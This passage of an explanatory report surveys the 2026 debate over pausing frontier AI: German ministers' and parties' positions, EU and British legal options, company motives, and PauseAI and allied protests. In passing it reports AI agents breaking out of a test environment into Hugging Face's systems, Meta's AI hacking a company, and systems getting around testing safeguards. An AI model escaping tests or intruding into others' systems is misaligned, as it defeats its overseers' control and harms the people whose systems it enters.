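Critics have complained for years that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In September 2026, the Stuttgarter Zeitung asked again, in *Diese konkreten Gefahren drohen durch Künstliche Intelligenz*, whether doomsday scenarios distract from real dangers. A ban on superintelligence would not ease the pressure that the voice actress described at the FairnessJetzt rally.

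Attention is limited, so it is plausible that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, but researchers have tested this claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about bias, false information or lost jobs. Participants in all groups remained more concerned about the present harms.

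The experiments measured what people thought after reading headlines, so they don't address the critics' other concerns about what ministers put on their agenda and what foundations fund. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't use that time to discuss actors' voices. But fear of superintelligence cannot have taken much away from other subjects at German universities if the country does not have a single professorship in AI safety.

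Hagendorff's account of a gradual loss of control also weakens the contrast between that risk and present harms. An authority that lets a program sort benefit applications and no longer checks its decisions gives up a small amount of control. If the program is biased, the authority is also harming people now. Outside testing and a legal duty to report incidents would help with both problems. But a pause on new frontier models would not address the present harms, because it would leave today's biased systems in use and actors' voices no safer.

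### The companies' motives

In Germany, the most common suspicion about Amodei's essay was that he had an ulterior motive. In *Entschleunigung mit Hintergedanken*, an article for the newspaper taz, Lagozinski (2026) reported that experts saw no altruism in the companies' wish to slow down. In its introduction to the nine statements, the Science Media Center named two possible interests. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also good advertising for it, and a company that has warned everyone in advance may find it easier to defend itself after an accident.

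Another suspicion is that large companies can welcome a safety rule that costs them money, because it burdens their smaller rivals more. Safety rules often cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. A certificate costing five million euros would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would take half the income of a start-up with ten million. *Wie KI-Kontrolle den europäischen Mittelstand treffen könnte* (Schulzki-Haddouti, 2026) reports that businesses in Europe were already worried. The *Mittelstand* is Germany's small and medium-sized firms.

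In the Weizenbaum-Institut interview *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, Koth, who researches how digital markets emerge, discusses the political and economic interests behind the companies' call for a slowdown. The interview begins with the question of why companies would demand rules that could restrict them. Koth had earlier argued that the private organisation of AI is itself the problem, and that only open, decentralised public infrastructure really drives innovation. By that argument, a licensing system that a few American companies help to design could make AI safer and still be a bad outcome, because the same companies would stay in charge.

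A pause could protect established AI companies even more than licences would. Existing models would remain in use, so a company whose model already exceeded the limit could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train one as good. This advantage would shrink as training became more efficient if the limit stayed fixed, but it could last as long as the pause if the authority kept lowering the limit to make the pause effective. PauseAI Germany's published demands do not address this advantage.

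A limit on training would not directly affect most small firms, because they buy or adapt models rather than train them from scratch. A pause would instead hurt companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and Europe has very few of them.

The leading companies would also have a great deal to lose from a pause. Fudan University's article put the valuation in Anthropic's planned share sale at close to a trillion dollars. Investors who pay such a price expect much better models, so an actual pause would threaten that valuation. Calling for a pause that never happens would not threaten it, so the companies' statements are weak evidence either way. Their conduct is better evidence, but it is mixed. OpenAI halted training twice at considerable cost. Anthropic gave METR access but withheld much of METR's evidence from the public.

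The employees' July statement is harder to explain as a market strategy. A first-day copy of its signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267 were anonymous and so gained no publicity by signing. Many employees own shares in their companies, so they had a financial interest, but it is hard to see how people at four competing companies could all expect the same rule to favour their own.

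Kokotajlo had even less to gain. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He now calls for stronger measures than any of the chief executives do.

The warnings could be true even if the companies have a selfish motive for making them, but such a motive is a reason to look closely at which rules they propose and who would enforce them. Rudl (2026), in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, a commentary for netzpolitik.org, complained that the industry had warned for years about technology it had released, and that hardly anything had improved because the companies set the terms of the debate. He wanted them to take real responsibility. A company that believes its own warnings can do so without waiting for China or a treaty, by supporting binding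 national rules and liability for the damage its models do.

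## Where do German politicians stand on a pause?

No member of the German government appears to have backed a pause on frontier models. The digital ministry rejected the idea on 14 September 2026, around the time of the first Berlin rally. Ministers do want international supervision of the most powerful AI, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a call for it a week later.

Positions on a pause can be compared on a five-step scale. The first step is no new rules. The second is testing and supervision, which would let companies build what they like as long as outsiders can check it. The third is a conditional slowdown, proposed by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in which developers would improve their models more slowly if certain conditions held. The fourth is a moratorium, which would stop new work for a time. The fifth is a treaty ban, which PauseAI Germany wants and which would make the stop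 binding under international law.

### The ministry's answer to Amodei

Responding to Amodei's essay of two days earlier, a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was not a viable option for Europe, according to 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026), a Chinese report that follows Reuters. The spokesperson said Europe needed more AI development and innovation to strengthen its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to run its own technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

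Amodei had asked developers to slow down, not to stop. A Danish report, B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026), also quotes the ministry as rejecting a stop. But the German report *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026) describes the government as sceptical about the American companies' wish to slow research and development. It is therefore unclear whether the spokesperson was rejecting any slowdown or only a complete stop. If it was only a stop, the ministry had rejected something closer to PauseAI Germany's demand than to Amodei's.

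The ministry also said it took the developers' warnings seriously. It said AI systems that break out of a test environment and get into other systems would be an "entirely new threat scenario" and would need new policies. OpenAI's models had done almost exactly this in July. *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, agrees with the Chinese report on these points.

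The ministry added that effective regulation would need both the United States and China, and that Germany was raising the subject in the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. China is not a member, so even a full agreement in the G7 would not meet the ministry's condition.

The next day Thomas Jarzombek (CDU), a state secretary in the same ministry, warned that Europe could become a spectator in AI. He thought Europeans were focusing too much on regulation and falling behind the United States and China, and he wanted companies to invest more in AI data centres, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026).

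Ursula von der Leyen, the German Christian Democrat who heads the European Commission, was more receptive to the warnings. On 16 September, Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) contrasted her view with that of President Trump, who had dismissed them. Within two days of each other, a state secretary from Merz's party favoured fewer obstacles and von der Leyen, from the same party, was open to slower development.

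### Wildberger's authority

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger had gone further than his spokesperson at the start of the month. He responded to recent incidents with AI agents by calling for an international authority modelled on nuclear oversight. "The risks are real," he said, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). The news was out by 3 September, and ZDF reported it the next day. OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face break-in about a week earlier.

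PauseAI Germany cites this proposal with approval, but the group wants an authority that could refuse training runs, which goes beyond nuclear inspection. The ministry's statement of 14 September makes it seem more likely that Wildberger had inspection in mind.

He has since pursued both supervision and growth. In late September he wanted closer international cooperation on regulating AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wildberger regt internationale Regulierung an* (2026). In October he proposed taxing revenue from AI, as ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) reported. By 19 November he was saying that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026). These positions are compatible, just as countries under nuclear inspection still build reactors. They are much harder to combine with a pause, which would forbid Europeans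 to train models as powerful as the ones they are trying to match.

### What Merz signed

The Finnish president's office published the declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Its 22 signatories are three foreign ministers, von der Leyen for the Commission, and 18 heads of state or government, including Merz. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 21 countries, one more than the Finnish list contains. Perhaps another country joined before the Dutch publication, or Finland was counted twice because both its president and its prime minister signed.

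The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

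This institution is the closest the government has come to PauseAI Germany's demand. It would have thresholds and a way to check them, but if a model crossed one, the states would only meet. The leaders committed only to exploring the idea. They did not specify the thresholds, set a deadline, or propose penalties or limits on training. taz's *Staatschefs fordern Regeln für menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reported that they wanted binding standards. That is a generous reading, because the text refers to "common standards" and uses the word "mandatory" only for testing before release.

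Mandatory testing would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test. Shared incident reports might have been more useful, since they could have helped OpenAI trace the intrusion to its own models sooner.

The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign. Neither did France, home to Mistral, or Britain, home to Google DeepMind.

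France and Britain did sign a second text seven weeks later, but Germany did not. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It is more specific than the September call. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and gave "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. Such a pause is an emergency measure that each company carries out itself, as OpenAI did in August and September. The governments promised confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

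Germany's absence from Paris is probably weak evidence of Merz's views, since 15 of the 20 countries on the Finnish list were also absent. It still looks odd because he had named France as a partner on technology a week earlier. One German company did sign, Black Forest Labs from Freiburg, which is best known for its image generators.

There is no evidence that the Berlin rallies influenced any of this. Wildberger made his proposal before either rally. The leaders who signed the September call cited warnings from scientists and executives, and AI systems that had got around testing safeguards, as their reasons. About 30 people had gathered at the Brandenburg Gate roughly a week before the call, when diplomats from 20 countries were probably well into drafting it. PauseAI Deutschland mentioned both the proposal and the call in its November press release but did not claim credit for them.

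### A question in Beijing

Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier spoke at Peking University on 29 October, three days before the second rally. In a passage that PauseAI Deutschland quotes, he asked how people could limit a technology of their own making "before it sets limits on us". He named no rule or institution there, so the passage doesn't fit anywhere on the scale.

The federal president is Germany's head of state, but his role is largely ceremonial and he cannot commit the country to a treaty. The fact that he raised the subject in Beijing matters more than how he worded it. The digital ministry considers China's participation essential, but no Chinese leader signed the September call, and Germany's efforts in the G7 do not include China because it is not a member.

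### The Digital Summit

The government's Digital Summit opened on Monday 2 November, the day after the second rally. Merz spoke in Berlin that day, very probably at the summit, though *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the event as an AI conference. He called digital sovereignty "a truly existential question", meaning the danger of depending on other people's technology, not human extinction.

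He answered that Germany should develop and run its own technology across the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort. In October, companies including Amazon and Nvidia had joined pledges to invest more than 225 billion euros. Germany also aims to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030.

At the growth rate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite for frontier training compute, the leading developers were achieving in one year the growth that Merz plans for Germany over about four. The comparison is rough, because the German figure covers a whole country's capacity and the other covers single training runs. But it suggests that Germany would not catch up with the leading developers under Merz's plan, and that German developers might work for years before reaching a limit such as PauseAI's 10^25 operations.

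There is no sign that the summit decided anything about frontier models, or that any of its speakers answered the protesters' request for a treaty. The chancellor's reported remarks were about building AI faster.

### The Greens and the other parties

Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the opposition Greens in the Bundestag, is the politician closest to the protesters' position. In a guest article for the news site T-Online, he and Jörn Pohl, who runs his office, argued that time was so short that politicians could hardly avoid declaring a moratorium on new AI applications. Unternehmen-Heute's *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* reported this on 14 September, the day the ministry rejected a stop.

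Von Notz and Pohl thought humanity was very close to a point of no return, and they did not want its survival to depend on the goodwill and moods of "a handful of tech oligarchs". They wrote that states had left the digital world largely unregulated for two decades, and that this had shifted power from governments to companies and shaken democracies. They wanted new international agreements with minimum rules, a body to monitor compliance, and closer supervision of AI laboratories. They thought only the UN had the standing to coordinate this.

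"Applications" is an awkward word for what they appear to fear. An application is a product built with a model, such as a program that sorts invoices. Taken literally, their moratorium would stop that program but might leave OpenAI free to train its next model. PauseAI Germany wants to stop the training and would allow the program. They probably meant powerful new systems, since they were writing about extinction, but a law would have to distinguish training a model from building products with it.

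The article gives the view of one senior Green and his colleague, and is not a party resolution or a motion in parliament. In its November release, PauseAI Germany mentioned Merz, Wildberger and Steinmeier but not von Notz, who had come closer to its demand than any of them.

It is unclear where the SPD, which governs with Merz's Christian Democrats, stands on a pause. Its justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, told a Berlin AI festival in mid-September that she would act more firmly against deepfakes, meaning convincing fake images, recordings and videos, but a pause on frontier models would not address that present harm. The positions of the Left and the AfD, the largest opposition party, are also unclear.

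### A pause from a trade fair

The festival where Hubig spoke called for an AI pause, according to DUP UNTERNEHMER-Magazin's *BIG BANG KI FESTIVAL fordert KI-Pause* (2026), a press release from the festival's opening day, 16 September. The organisers expected 11,153 guests over two days, several hundred times as many as PauseAI Germany counted at the Brandenburg Gate that week.

The guests had come to talk about AI in business, though, and nobody seems to have asked them to vote on a pause. In the headline of the closing release, DUP UNTERNEHMER-Magazin's *Hubig kündigt schärferes Vorgehen gegen Deepfakes an* (2026), the demand came only from the organiser, Jens de Buhr, while Alexander Britz, a manager at Microsoft, asked for a code of conduct. Companies usually sign such codes voluntarily, so Britz's proposal would leave them free to keep training models.

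De Buhr's call is still notable because he makes money from interest in AI. It came four days after Amodei's essay, which is more likely to have prompted it than a rally of 30 people, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

Economists raised different concerns. ntv reported that the economist Marcel Fratzscher wanted more state control of AI and warned of a "threat to our existence". On the morning of 14 September, Unternehmen-Heute ran a headline about economists who feared that Europe would become marginal in the AI competition. The 225 billion euros in pledges may be better evidence of what large companies expect than any speech. Investors could still earn money during a pause from data centres that run existing models, but they would presumably have pledged less if they had expected a pause.

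### The positions on the scale

| Who | What they want | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jarzombek (CDU) | Less focus on regulation, more data centres | Close to no new rules |
| Alexander Britz, Microsoft | A code of conduct | No new rules, if the code is voluntary |
| Friedrich Merz (CDU) | Testing before release, perhaps an international institution | Testing and supervision |
| Karsten Wildberger (CDU) | An authority modelled on nuclear oversight | Testing and supervision |
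| Marcel Fratzscher, economist | More state control | Testing and supervision |
| Black Forest Labs | Outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms | Testing and supervision |
| Ursula von der Leyen (CDU), European Commission | Testing, with sympathy for a slower pace | Between supervision and a conditional slowdown |
| Konstantin von Notz (Greens) | A stop to new AI applications, plus minimum rules | Moratorium |
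| Jens de Buhr, festival organiser | An AI pause | Moratorium |
| PauseAI Germany | A ban on superintelligence and approval of training runs | Treaty ban |

Wildberger and the PauseAI Germany protesters both consider the risks real and want an international authority, and neither believes that rules can work without the United States and China. The government and PauseAI Germany disagree about what should happen when a company wants to train a more powerful model. The call that Merz signed would have states meet once the model had crossed a threshold, while PauseAI Germany's proposed treaty would require the company to get permission before it started training.

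The authority Wildberger proposes could still become useful to PauseAI Germany, despite the limited purpose the government intends for it. Both the authority and a pause would require trained inspectors and agreed access to data centres, which governments would need years to arrange. If the authority existed, its members could later give it the power to refuse a training run. That possibility gives PauseAI Germany a reason to support the proposal and opponents of a pause a reason to examine its terms closely.

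### What Germany could do alone

The Bundestag could ban large training runs in Germany, but it would have to justify restricting the freedom of research protected by the German constitution. The ban would also stop very little, because no leading developer trains its frontier models in Germany.

Germany has more influence over hardware. ASML's most advanced lithography machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and nobody could replace either supplier quickly. Germany could in time restrict the world's supply of new AI chips by blocking these exports. But the same machines make chips for phones and laptops, and an export ban would damage two of Germany's best technology companies and start a serious dispute with the Netherlands and the United States. No German politician seems to have suggested a ban. A more realistic contribution would be for Zeiss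 and Trumpf to help inspectors keep track of new machines under a treaty.

### What the EU could do

Von der Leyen's sympathy for a slower pace prompted Euronews to publish *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026) ("Can the EU really slow AI down, despite von der Leyen's promise?"). The EU can slow the arrival of models in Europe. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to three per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

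The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep an American model out of Europe but could not forbid the training run in Texas that produced it. Keeping a model out of Europe would also do little to protect against a loss of control. Hugging Face's servers would have been just as exposed to OpenAI's agents even if the models had not been sold in Europe.

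The threat of losing European customers may still persuade companies to test more before each release, which would be a mild slowdown. Germany can press the Commission to use its powers firmly, but it can't use them itself. The EU would have to amend the Act to turn it into a pause. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the European Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree to it.

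### Diplomacy without the two main parties

The remaining route, which PauseAI Germany recommends, is for Germany to start a treaty with its European partners and Britain. At the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies, and on 6 July the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with all 193 member states invited. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the US and China, the two most important countries, moved further apart over that summer.

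A group of smaller countries could draft a treaty, agree on inspection methods and then offer it to the United States and China to sign. The September call could serve as a start, since it remains open to other leaders. But a treaty without those two powers would bind mainly countries that have no frontier models to pause. The government cites this as a reason not to stop in Europe, while the protesters see it as a reason to negotiate with Washington and Beijing.

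### The British bill

Britain's parliament has gone further than Germany's, at least formally. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He used a ten minute rule motion, which lets an ordinary member speak for ten minutes in favour of a new bill. UK Parliament (2026) lists the motion on that day's agenda.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, wrote the text. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ from the version Sobel introduced, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would give the authorities powers to monitor, restrict and, if necessary, prohibit systems that might lead to one. Under the bill, Britain would also lead negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's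 *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

This is close to what PauseAI Germany wants, except that it would use a national law until there is a treaty. Such a law would have more effect in Britain than in Germany because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although Google could move the work elsewhere.

The bill will almost certainly fail. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that the British government won't support it, though ministers were considering narrower measures on risks to national security. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the legal news service Out-Law. Their sponsors often use them to draw attention to a subject. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill.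 No step by a German politician has a comparable documented link to PauseAI Germany.

PauseAI Deutschland describes the British bill as cross-party and said on 1 November that the Bundestag had no comparable initiative. That still seems to be true in early December. Procedure partly explains the difference. A single British MP can introduce a bill, but members of the Bundestag need the backing of a parliamentary group or of five per cent of the house (32 members). The Greens have 85 seats and could introduce one on their own.

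## How do the Berlin rallies compare with AI protests in other countries?

About 90 people attended PauseAI Germany's second Berlin rally, fewer than at the largest AI protests abroad but more than at several others. In 2026, several hundred people marched on Saturdays in London and in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. On weekdays, reporters in San Francisco twice found only about two dozen protesters, slightly fewer than at the first Berlin rally.

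### London and Brussels

The best-documented protest of the year took place in London on Saturday 28 February. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new campaign against the harm AI already does, and some smaller groups. Protesters marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google and demanded that the chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI described such support as the first step towards binding international regulation.

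Reports put attendance at this march at 300 or 500, and both figures may be right. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 people at the peak. It attributes the 500 to Pull the Plug, which counted the whole day, including an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. PauseAI wrote "around 500" in a list of its posts but "more than 300" in its press release. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with Berlin. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) describes "thousands" of marchers, which seems to be a sincere mistake but is too high by about a factor of ten.

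Five days earlier, on a Monday afternoon, PauseAI had called a one-hour demonstration outside the European Parliament in Brussels. Its demand, the closest to Berlin's, was that the EU start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier systems beyond the current state of the art (PauseAI, 2026). The demonstration ended a three-day conference for PauseAI's volunteers from Europe and beyond, so the organisers could expect many committed supporters to be in the city already. There seems to be no published attendance count.

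PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September, within a day or so of the first Berlin rally. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days, but did not say how many came to the protest. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Foot that he was one of only two people at the branch's first protest, in 2023.

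The largest attendance figure of the year, and the least certain, is around 1,000 for a PauseAI rally on Saturday 21 November. It comes from Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on the website Auton AI News. The rally was apparently in London, though Mills did not name the city or say who counted the crowd. Neither PauseAI nor an established newspaper seems to have confirmed the number.

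The figure of 1,000 is at least plausible. In June, *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reported that attendance at the branch's protests had doubled very roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 at the end of February would grow to about 710 by 21 November, and the September sign-ups could explain a larger crowd. If the 1,000 was a total for the whole day, as the 500 in February was, the peak may have been nearer 600.

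Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion held the March Against the Machines. Protesters walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reported hundreds of protesters. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a report for Telugu readers in India, called it a huge protest but gave no number.

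### San Francisco and the American walkout

Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*, for the local news site Mission Local, that hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 11 July. They carried a large banner that read "Stop the AI Race". The public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face the day before, and Dario Amodei's essay was two months away, so neither event contributed to the turnout.

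The crowd was much smaller in September, although the news was far more alarming. The campaign group Stop the AI Race held a rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, on the morning of Thursday 17 September, when most supporters would have been at work. Torrez (2026), reporting for the television station KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people.

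A walkout across the United States followed on Tuesday 20 October. Irreplaceable, a non-profit that started in August, organised it under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, including about two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Nobody seems to have published a national total. It would be about 1,200 if every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, which may not have been typical.

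| Date in 2026 | Place | Organisers | Main demand | Attendance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 23 February | Brussels | PauseAI | EU should start talks on a pause treaty | Unknown | – |
| Sat 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly back a pause | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Organisers |
| Sat 11 July | San Francisco | Marchers with a Stop the AI Race banner | End the race to build the most powerful AI | Hundreds | Reporter |
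| Mid-September, probably a weekday | Berlin | PauseAI Germany | Slow AI development | About 30 | Organisers |
| Tue 15 September | London | PauseAI UK | Government should stop the next generation of AI | Unknown | – |
| Thu 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | End the race | About two dozen | Reporter |
| Tue 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | Freeze AI until there are rules | About two dozen in San Francisco | Reporter |
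| Sun 1 November | Berlin | PauseAI Germany | Pause treaty | About 90 | Organisers |
| Sat 21 November | Apparently London | PauseAI | Moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000, unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Sat 5 December | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds | News report |

Every protest in the table that drew hundreds was on a Saturday, and no weekday protest with a known crowd size drew more than about 30 people. Organisers also tend to choose Saturdays for the marches they spend longest preparing, so the day can't explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern supports the suspicion that much of PauseAI Germany's extra turnout in November came from moving to a Sunday.

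### What each coalition wants

PauseAI campaigns mainly on loss of control. Miller's post says that PauseAI UK focuses on the risks of human-level and superhuman AI rather than current harms. Its members may also talk about lost jobs or autonomous weapons, because many people find these easier to imagine than extinction. Miller thinks such worries can lead people to worry about extinction too, but the group's demand stays the same. He thinks campaigners are often tempted to weaken their demands, and he is glad that the group's main demand is in its name.

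Pull the Plug's call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed concerns about misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train models, and the spread of data centres. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction. People could register for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

Pull the Plug wants regulation and, above all, democratic control. It calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should develop. An assembly could hear all the evidence, vote for strict copyright rules and still let companies train larger models. That outcome would meet Pull the Plug's demand for a democratic procedure but not PauseAI's demand for a pause.

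In the United States, Irreplaceable has the widest alliance. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable quotes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who fear that AI could kill everyone, and says AI is also destroying jobs, harming the climate and putting communities under surveillance. Its message can therefore appeal both to people who fear extinction and to people worried about their jobs.

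A broad alliance draws people whom a group like PauseAI would struggle to reach. At the February march in London, the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked had not been following a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated the week's AI news. Three of the marchers were picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Miller wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers. If he meant the marchers, PauseAI accounted for at most 150 of the 300, and the alliance at least doubled the crowd.

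More partners don't always bring more people, though. With 18 partners, Irreplaceable drew about two dozen protesters to OpenAI's office on a Tuesday. The December march could draw on unions, students and climate activists, yet it appears from the available figures to have been smaller than PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier. Cold weather or tiredness after another recent march could explain that, and the 1,000 figure may be too high. Irreplaceable did clearly gain geographical reach, since PauseAI has not held protests in 50 American places on one day.

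The drawback is that a government can satisfy part of the crowd without pausing anything. One sign outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A city could meet that demand by making data centres use less water, and Parliament could meet the illustrators' demand with a law on payment for training data. Neither measure would stop a training run. PauseAI's proposed pause would leave existing data centres running, although companies would have less reason to build new ones.

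Speakers can also stray from the subject. At the February march Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Corporate power was a good reason to attend for people who distrust large technology companies, but a minister looking for a specific request would have learned little from the speech.

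A coalition's politics can put people off too. Many of Irreplaceable's partners belong to the American left, and one of them, Schools Drop ICE, campaigns about the US immigration enforcement agency. A conservative who fears superintelligence might not march with them. Miller keeps PauseAI UK strictly non-partisan and limits it to one issue, which avoids this problem but gives trade unions and climate groups less reason to bring their members.

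PauseAI Germany has stayed close to Miller's approach, and no union or climate group appears to have helped organise its November rally. Berlin's closest equivalent to Pull the Plug is the FairnessJetzt campaign, which seems to have held a separate event the same weekend.

### Support without a march

People can also support a pause from home by signing a petition to the EU's institutions and member states, which the campaign organisation WeMove Europe launched with PauseAI in August. The petition, *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026) ("AI should serve us, not the tech billionaires!"), begins with the news that Meta's AI had hacked a real company. It asks the EU to stop the development of AI systems with dangerous capabilities until their safety is assured, and to support a global body that would work for a temporary halt until there is a treaty.

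Like the marches, the petition combines several demands. Besides a pause, these include stricter data protection, legal liability for AI companies, and AI that serves the common good instead of investors. Someone could sign because of any one of these, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for a pause than attending a rally at the Brandenburg Gate. Signing is also much easier, particularly for someone who lives far from Berlin.

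The petition seems to have no public signature count. WeMove Europe can try to reach the more than 700,000 people it says are in its community. If one in a hundred of them signed, the petition would have about 7,000 names, several times the combined attendance at all the PauseAI protests in 2026 with a known count.

### The charge that the protests are manufactured

Some critics doubt that such protests express real public concern. Eastman (2026) argued this in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on 21 September on the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection. She covered protests in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue near Seattle, and in Poland, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

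The T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned ahead and spent some money, but this is true of nearly every demonstration, including sincere ones. They are therefore weak evidence for the headline's suggestion that the protest was manufactured. Better evidence would be a sponsor hidden behind the organisers, or paid attendees. Eastman herself described the group that marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 18 September as small, and a rich sponsor who wanted to fake a popular movement would presumably have paid for a bigger one.

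The September protests in Berlin, London and San Francisco took place within a few days of each other because the protesters had all just read the same news. PauseAI's branches also coordinate openly with each other. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree at Leicester on hold to work against the risk of extinction. She volunteers for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

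The groups' statements about their funding suggest that they are small, at least in Europe. Miller put the whole cost of PauseAI UK, including staff, at about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of it but could do so only until the end of June. By 11 June, Miller had raised about £5,000 from individuals. He gave these figures while asking for donations, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage, but a front for a wealthy backer would probably not have come so close to running out of money.

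PauseAI Germany had no declared income for 2025. Miller wrote that only PauseAI Global and the separate American organisation had received significant funding by June. A search for a powerful donor would therefore do better to start with the grants to those two organisations than with the German branch in Halle.

Pull the Plug collects donations online. In *Let People Control AI*, it offered supporters buses to the December march for whatever they could pay. It describes its founders as "a small group of ordinary people", although one of them, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded Extinction Rebellion and has experience organising protests.

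The charge fits Irreplaceable best, though still not very well. Experienced campaigners set it up in August, advertised for staff and had a national walkout ready by October, so the walkout was organised from above rather than spontaneous. But the founders named their partners publicly, and unions and civil rights groups have organised protests this way for generations. A list of Irreplaceable's largest donors would help show whether anyone else is behind it.

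### Is Berlin small?

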